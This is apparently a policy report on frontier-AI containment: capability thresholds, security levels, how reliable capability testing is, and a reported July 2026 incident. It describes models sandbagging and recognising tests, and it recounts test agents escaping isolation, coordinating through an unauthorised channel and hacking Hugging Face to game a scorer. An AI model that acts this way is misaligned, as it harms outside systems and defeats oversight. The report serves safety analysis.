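| April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities overall, not to the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress |

The threshold in force since July is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. A doubling means two years' normal progress in one year. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

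The April clarification made a large difference. Capability grows through both better methods and more training compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of labour:

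speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)².

Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra put the current figure at about ten, because discoveries take more work once the easiest have been made. A threshold at twice the productivity of researchers would therefore have come much earlier and left more time to build SL4 security.

The July change excludes a different case, in which progress would have slowed by half without AI but stays constant with it. AI has then doubled what the pace would have been, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, since the trend might simply continue. The company wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits it has found hard to define. That aim is reasonable, but for containment, a model that doubles a research laboratory's output is worth stealing even if the laboratory's overall pace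 of progress stays constant.

### November 2026: Anthropic meets its own threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two research thresholds, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. METR (2026) reviewed that month's Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

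The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the unredacted report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

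METR's broader study found that progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 around that estimate. A threshold of two falls near the middle of this interval, so the estimate could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra read the same study as evidence that Anthropic already had.

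On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had concluded in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's research as a whole. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

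Counting expectations was sensible because evidence of faster progress appears only after the research has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. An early warning gives more time to strengthen weight security. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and forecasts for future models were among the material that Anthropic had stopped METR from publishing.

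Meeting the capability threshold had far fewer automatic consequences than the 2023 policy suggested. Anthropic recommends that the industry meet roughly SL4 at this threshold, but said that no frontier developer had reached that level as of August. The company itself plans to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats from staff and from models. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and report on all this work, subject to outside review. In the filing, the company wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

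Some of the remaining duties, namely compulsory outside review and the promises to delay development, apply to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming any model that meets it. The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model it "will imminently develop", but the rule on outside review does not. A containment standard should avoid this gap by tying these duties to the declaration.

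Anthropic took a further step within three weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had said in April that it was free to pause even when its policy did not require it. A pause on releases protects the public from misuse of those models, but it does not stop anyone from stealing the weights and may make theft more attractive.

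Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's general approach in an essay published the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that good practices spread through competition for staff. Recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. The essay also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei's account of recruitment is anecdotal, though the spread of frameworks after 2023 is consistent with it. His call for legislation suggests that he does not expect example alone to be enough at the higher levels.

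Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and the July text, version 3.4, was still the newest version listed.

### Which capability calls for which security?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" and recommends a RAND security level for each. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

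| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice to the industry | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2 | High security standard |
| Helps experts create new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, for more uses | Roughly SL4 | No separate level | Critical: halt development until a standard exists |
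| Gives major help with serious cyberattacks | No threshold | No threshold | SL2 | High security standard; halt at Critical |
| Doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research | Roughly SL4 | SL3 | No exact equivalent |
| Fully automates AI research | Ambitious security research | Roughly SL4 | SL4 | Critical: halt development until a standard exists |

The rows match only approximately because each company words its thresholds differently. OpenAI's High level for AI research, for example, means that a model has the same effect as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its Critical level includes a fivefold speed-up lasting several months.

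Even allowing for this, the companies set different security levels for the same danger. For a model that helps a novice with a known pathogen, Google DeepMind sets SL2, which is meant to stop a single competent professional. Anthropic protects such a model against criminal groups as well. Anthropic's choice seems better, since terrorists are among those most likely to steal such a model. For a model that doubles the pace of AI progress, Google DeepMind's SL3 is one level below what Anthropic advises but in line with what Anthropic has built.

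OpenAI's High security standard describes kinds of protection, such as access management, layered defences and outside audits. It is hard to compare with the other two frameworks because it does not use RAND's levels or commit to stopping a particular class of attacker. OpenAI's instruction to halt at Critical, the strictest entry in the table, takes the place of a containment level that nobody has yet designed. OpenAI would have to either write that standard or stop.

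Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking, so hacking ability would raise a model's security only indirectly, through the thresholds for research or sabotage. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threats, while granting that they might be less catastrophic than the others. The omission matters more for containment than for misuse, because hacking ability attracts state thieves and could also help a model escape.

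The companies also differ on when protection has to be in place. OpenAI requires its High safeguards before deployment, and requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. Google DeepMind reviews the safety case before it launches a model to the public and, for its research thresholds, also before large-scale use inside the company. Anthropic's older rule on storing models was the clearest, but version 3.0 of its policy replaced it with plans and reports that cover internal models without forbidding the company to keep them.

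Limits on use can wait until release, since customers cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, but weights need protection sooner because a thief can copy them months earlier. OpenAI's rule could leave a High model under ordinary protection from the end of training until launch, when few people outside the company would know what it could do.

None of the three companies has made an unconditional promise. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would help society only if every relevant developer adopted them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's rewrite brought the company closer to positions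 its rivals had held for about a year.

### How outsiders scored the frameworks

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published scores for twelve companies' frameworks, based on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The best framework scored 35% and the worst 8%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or stated which capabilities would make them pause development.

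SaferAI uses "containment measures" narrowly, to mean mainly the information security that controls access to a model. It graded companies on whether they had defined these measures precisely for each threshold, and on whether they had shown in advance that the measures would be sufficient. Google DeepMind partly meets the first criterion because it uses RAND's security levels, a standard written outside the company.

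Those scores predate Anthropic's rewrite, which made the policy less precise about future controls. Anthropic would reply that a precise list can be wrong, and the history of the sixfold buffer partly supports this. But it had options besides a fixed list and an open-ended argument. Following RAND, it could have defined ASL-4 as protection against state hackers, published the controls it then thought necessary, and updated them as attacks improved. It would still have had to admit that it could not meet the level, but everyone would have known what the level required.

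## How reliably can dangerous capabilities be measured?

A rule that ties security to dangerous abilities works only if testers can tell whether a model has them. A model may be more dangerous than its scores suggest because the testers used it badly, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. It may also be less dangerous than its scores suggest, because answering questions about a pathogen is easier than growing one.

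Developers tend to start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones if the results don't reassure them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes three stages of testing. The developer first compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it already considers safe. If the new model scores higher, the developer tests it for skills that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. If the model has those skills, people attempt a harmless version of an attack's main steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares how many in each group succeed.

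### Tests that models have outgrown

A written test is better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to coach a novice through it, but correct answers do not show that a model would be useful in the lab.

Biology tests lost much of their value in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Anthropic used biology as its example of the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

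*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's best task-based tests of AI research have also saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

Harder tests help for a while, but METR observes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months. It estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A containment standard that named a particular benchmark would need a quick way to replace it.

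### Weak elicitation

A model's test score depends on the prompts, tools and time that testers give it. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and too little of it makes the model look weaker than it is. In 2024 Google's Project Naptime gave language models some of the tools that human security researchers use, including a debugger and a way to run code. On a standard set of tests for one kind of software flaw, the best published score rose from 0.05 to the maximum of 1.00. Anyone relying on the earlier score would have concluded that models could hardly find such flaws.

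People can also fail to get a model's best performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The group with AI was 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Yet the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

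A study of novices estimates what novices can do with a model today. This is useful for deciding how to protect a public chatbot, but less useful for deciding how to protect the weights, because a thief may be better at using the model or may leave it to work alone. The security level should depend on the best score that any reasonable method produces.

A model that refuses a task can also look unable to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's good practices for reliable measurement include checking for refusals, varying the prompts and making sure that the test questions were not in the training data. Someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away, so tests that decide how well the weights are secured should use a version of the model that does not refuse.

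### Sandbagging and test recognition

Better prompts may not help evaluators measure a model that deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on arithmetic questions fell from 99% to 34% when it had a reason to score low, although nobody had trained it to sandbag.

The UK AI Security Institute tested ways of catching such behaviour in an exercise published in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability, and a second team tried to identify those models. It could not do so reliably from the models' answers or internal activity. A little further training on a correct example of the task consistently brought out the hidden ability. But it sometimes improved the models that hid nothing too, so an improvement did not prove that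 a model had been hiding ability.

That ambiguity matters less for containment than for judging a model's honesty. If brief training raises a model's score, a thief could do the same training, so the security level should be based on the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. However, researchers had deliberately altered the models used in the exercise, and a model that learned by itself to hide its abilities might be harder to correct.

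A model can behave differently under test only if it can tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and records of past tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Today's models are much stronger and may well do better.

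Recognising a test does not lower a model's score unless the model also has some reason to do badly. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's claim that test recognition only partly undermines its checks on model behaviour. Recognition changes little if a model is harmless, but the checks may fail if it is dangerous, which is the case they exist for. He thinks that deliberate sandbagging would probably come to light over time, but that a model that tries less hard on some work would be harder to catch.

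Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as planning without revealing the plan in their written reasoning. Much of the evidence came from tests in which models did badly at such concealment. The argument is partly circular, because a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise those tests. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

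Reading a model's reasoning offers some protection against misleading results. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, as METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Reviewing the reasoning depends on the written text showing what the model is really doing, and METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

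### The wet-lab trial of 2025

Even a test free of deception may be a poor guide to real-world harm. The best evidence on this comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using harmless materials, they worked on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

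A computer assigned 76 people at random to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous content. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

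| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimate pooled across tasks | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The interval for the main result runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rate observed in the internet group, which worked without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would have meant nine or ten people finishing with AI.

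Other results favoured AI more. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers chose the pooled analysis only after the trial, because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. They concluded that mid-2025 models gave a modest benefit, with a plausible upper limit of about 2.6 times for an average task.

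This was less than most experts had expected. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

One explanation for the shortfall is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that the models had also given a lot of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' notebooks for the DNA task, where people had to pick the right fragments from a library before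 doing any work by hand.

The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably an upper limit for the whole group. Still, choosing fragments is a computer task, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that badly hindered participants in 2025.

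*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, inexperience is less of a barrier to misuse than the trial's low completion rates suggest.

The trial may also have made the work easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain restricted materials, and did a simplified version of the DNA assembly. But a determined attacker could take more than eight weeks and practise using the models, whereas 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more. The result gives some reassurance about mid-2025 models but little about later ones.

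### Newer models arrive before the results

The trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. It ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. METR counted four launches of frontier models during the eight weeks alone. Participants received GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they cannot wait for such a study. Stronger models were also available by the time results came in from a wet-lab trial that Anthropic supported.

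Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. METR proposed running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. It accepted that a model might turn out after release to need stronger safeguards. It thought a few months of higher risk might be tolerable if the developer could tighten the safeguards later and misuse was unlikely.

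This reasoning suits chatbot filters but not the security of model weights. If the weights were stolen six months before a trial finished, the developer could only use the results to judge how serious the theft was.

There is also no comparable trial for the most demanding threshold in biology. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for a model that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon, and a trial with novices does not measure that ability. METR notes that studies with experts would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

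### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

No single test measures how much a model contributes to AI research. Anthropic has assessed this using staff surveys, internal tests and the pace of its own progress. METR published three reviews of this evidence in 2026.

Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because it had too few respondents, its answer choices were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people are poor at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the danger from AI that greatly accelerates research without fully automating it.

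METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low because its own tests of the model supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic was probably right, but a reader of the report could not have known that. As METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the case relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

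The August report, which put the acceleration below a factor of two, had a different weakness. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. With a threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97, readers' understanding of the result depends on whether it is described as "about two" or "less than two".

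The October assessment went much further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models for the work. The table shows how fast Anthropic's models were improving, as a multiple of the pace before October 2025.

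| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal capability index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A reader could take 1.1 as almost no change and 2.9 as a dramatic one. METR suggested two reasons the figure might be lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

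The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how much AI helps with the less defined parts of research.

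Two measures of the same model can also disagree. In Anthropic's August report, an unreleased model scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the internal index, a gap equal to about a month's progress. But on a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guessed that the index understated the model's abilities because Anthropic had built it for internal work and had not given it a full range of general skills. A threshold based on the index would hardly have distinguished the two models.

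Anthropic said it redacted evidence to avoid helping other developers. Publishing the redacted evidence would let others check the conclusion but might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Expert judgement is not a dependable substitute for measurement either. In the wet-lab trial, forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team underestimated AI's effect on AI research, where it had not expected a substantial acceleration.

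### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that 100 models take a test for a dangerous ability, and that 20 of them really are over the threshold. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 16 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones, and passes 4 dangerous models and 72 harmless ones. A model that passes still has a chance of

4 / (4 + 72) ≈ 5%

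of being over the threshold.

If weak elicitation or sandbagging causes the test to catch only half of the dangerous models, ten of them pass along with the same 72 harmless ones. The chance that a passing model is dangerous then rises to 10 / 82, or about 12%. The risk has more than doubled, but a developer watching its pass rate would probably not notice, because the number of models that pass has risen only from 76 to 82.

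A trial as weak as the wet-lab study does worse. If it had a 36% chance of catching a dangerous model and the usual 5% false-alarm rate, about 14% of the models that passed would be over the threshold, not much better than the 20% the developer started with.

Whether a 5% chance is acceptable depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, M the cost of protecting a dangerous model too weakly, and F the cost of protecting a harmless one too strongly. The stricter level is worth its cost if

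*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F.

A model that passes the better test still belongs at the stricter level if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. For the weaker test, just over 7 times as bad is enough.

The developer can also change the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 95% of the dangerous models but flag 30% of the harmless ones. The next table compares the options for the same 100 models.

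| Rule | Dangerous models held too loosely | Harmless models held too tightly | Cheapest when a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | 4 | 8 | 0.5 to 5.3 times a false alarm |
| Stricter line | 1 | 24 | 5.3 to 56 times |
| Strict level for every model | 0 | 80 | More than 56 times |

Nobody has good figures for the harm done by missed dangers and false alarms, but its rough size is clear for some steps between levels. Moving a model from SL2 to SL3 costs money and causes some inconvenience, whereas failing to move it could give a criminal group a model that can advise on weapons. A missed danger there is probably well over five times as harmful as a false alarm, which favours a strict threshold even if it produces many false alarms. Moving a model to SL5 may prevent the company from selling it at all. A false alarm then does much more harm, so a regulator should want better evidence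 before requiring SL5, unless the possible harm from a missed danger has grown by as much.

### Outside testers, repeated tests and safety margins

Outside review has the best record of the usual remedies, though only in a few cases. METR found the miscounted survey answer and the misleading phrase about a factor of two. SecureBio and RAND found that the wet-lab paper had counted people as having the right materials even when they then used the wrong ones. Developers can miss even large mistakes in their own tests. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began after problems at OpenAI.

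Limited access restricts what outside reviewers can find. Lorica points out that even in the October assessment, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Outside review is also slow, and eleven weeks is a long time to wait for a security level if a model's weights are already on a server.

Repeating a test helps only if the second test can make different errors from the first. In the worked example, suppose each model has to pass two tests, each of which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the tests' errors are unrelated, only about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous, but false alarms rise from 8 to about 15. If both tests miss the same models because they use the same poor prompts, the share of dangerous models among those that pass stays at 5%. A second test should therefore use different tools, different testers or further training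 of the model. The UK exercise most directly supports further training.

Tests also need repeating because their results go out of date. The advice that proved inadequate in the 2025 trial had improved by 2026, so evaluators could not safely apply the old result to a newer model.

Large gains from better elicitation show that developers need some safety margin, but no experiment has established how wide it should be, which is partly why Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer. One practical method is to base the margin on the measurement error. METR's main estimate of 1.9 had an upper limit of 2.8, about one and a half times as high. With a similar error, a developer that wanted to be reasonably sure of acting before progress had actually doubled would have to act when it measured an increase of about 1.4 times.

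## How should a level be assigned, and how should a model be held while it is tested?

A developer has to contain a new model while finding out which security level the model needs. Thorough testing makes this harder because testers measure a model's full ability by removing its refusals, giving it tools and letting it reason at length. The model is then at its most dangerous, and the developer doesn't yet know what it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of two models that were being tested this way.

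### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking because they would have hidden the models' underlying ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

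Most of the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents, copies of a model that each work on a task, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. They found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, of which 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that their answers would pass as legitimately found.

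Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 20 July. It had also missed earlier warnings. A team had noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, and on 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it.

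OpenAI then shut down the tests and moved the research model's weights to restricted storage. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of that model and of others derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A different model had escaped shortly before. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* noted that, a day before taking responsibility for the breach, OpenAI had described an unreleased model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

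Some safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at that threshold. If the experts were right, the test required stronger containment, but OpenAI could learn this only from the test's result.

### Two models of similar size

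The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI described it as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training happened while agents were already communicating through unauthorised channels.

If "scale" means parameters or training compute, a trigger based on either would have put the two models at about the same level. The same level might have been right for both, since Sol agents also ran code on Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. But a developer that has sold one model without serious trouble could easily assume that another of the same size needs no extra care, and the July incident is a good reason not to assume this.

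The way OpenAI ran the models also made a large difference. In later experiments, a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public products. This supports WHO's view that a level should depend on the procedure as well as the microbe. But the reduction can't be relied on if a model is stolen, because a thief would not keep OpenAI's instructions.

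A containment standard therefore needs two decisions about each model. The security level for its stored weights should depend on what a thief could do with them, and the conditions for running it should depend on the tools, instructions and freedom it will have.

### Which safeguards can stay on during a test

Testers have to remove refusals and classifiers, but they can keep monitoring and isolation at full strength.

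OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had by then improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. The rule also covers all other tool use by its Astra models, which OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. This kind of rule is useful before a model has been assigned a level, because the developer only has to judge whether the new model is roughly as capable as a familiar one.

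OpenAI also now says that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, responders had let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Pausing by default is better for a model with unknown abilities.

The order of the tests also matters. A developer can start with written questions and no tools, move on to short hacking tasks, and use those results to decide how strictly to isolate the model for longer ones. In OpenAI's tests, agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the unauthorised message board, so the longest runs belong in the strictest environment. Staging the tests this way solves much of the circularity, but a model that hides its ability in the early tests would reach the later ones under weak containment. The final environment should therefore be strict even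 if the early results are reassuring.

A strict test site should be easier to build than a company-wide SL5 network, because it needs no connection to customers and only a small team has to work there. Developers, or a government acting for several of them, could have one years before they could convert their data centres to SL5.

Badly designed tasks add to the danger. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. Testers could also remove broken tasks, but they can't always tell which ones are broken, and they need the hardest tasks to find a strong model's limits.

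### A rule that takes the highest tier

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model has an unusually explicit rule for turning test results into a single level. It has three tiers of access. Tier 1 is for learning and can be open to everyone. Tier 2 is for research and development, with more checks on users as capability rises. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, and only approved organisations can use it.

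A system gets a tier on each of four axes:

- **Capability**, estimated from training compute, benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities, with the last carrying the most weight between Tiers 2 and 3.
- **Autonomy**, on a scale from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3.
- **Domain**, which raises the tier of a system built for or used in fields such as biological design or critical infrastructure.
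- **Usage and safety**, which covers the system's declared purpose and the evidence that its safeguards work.

The highest tier on any axis decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

Suppose a developer offers a mathematics tutor for education. Its purpose and subject suggest Tier 1, and its test scores suggest Tier 2. If it can also act for days on a student's online accounts without asking, its autonomy puts it in Tier 3, and its harmless purpose cannot lower that tier.

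The rule's tiers determine who may use a system, but not how securely a developer must hold it. A company could meet the conditions for Tier 3 by checking its customers, recording their activity and not publishing the weights, and still store the weights with poor security. Every frontier model would also be in Tier 3, so the tiers don't help with choosing among SL3, SL4 and SL5, which is the hardest choice in containment.

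Taking the highest result still makes sense for containment, because someone who steals a model gets all of its abilities at once. But the axes need some changes, shown in the table.

| Axis | When setting the level for stored weights | When setting the conditions for running |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Use the best result from any reasonable method | Use the best result with the tools available |
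| Autonomy | Assume the most autonomy a thief could give the model | Use the autonomy it will actually have |
| Domain | Count specialised training, but not where customers use it | Count both |
| Usage and safety | Ignore the declared purpose, and count only safeguards that a thief could not remove | Count the purpose and the working safeguards |

Taking the highest result also produces more false alarms. If each of four axes wrongly raises the level of 10% of harmless models, and the errors are independent, about 34% of harmless models are rated too high on at least one axis (1 − 0.9⁴). A standard with many triggers therefore needs a more accurate test for each one, or a quick way to correct mistakes.

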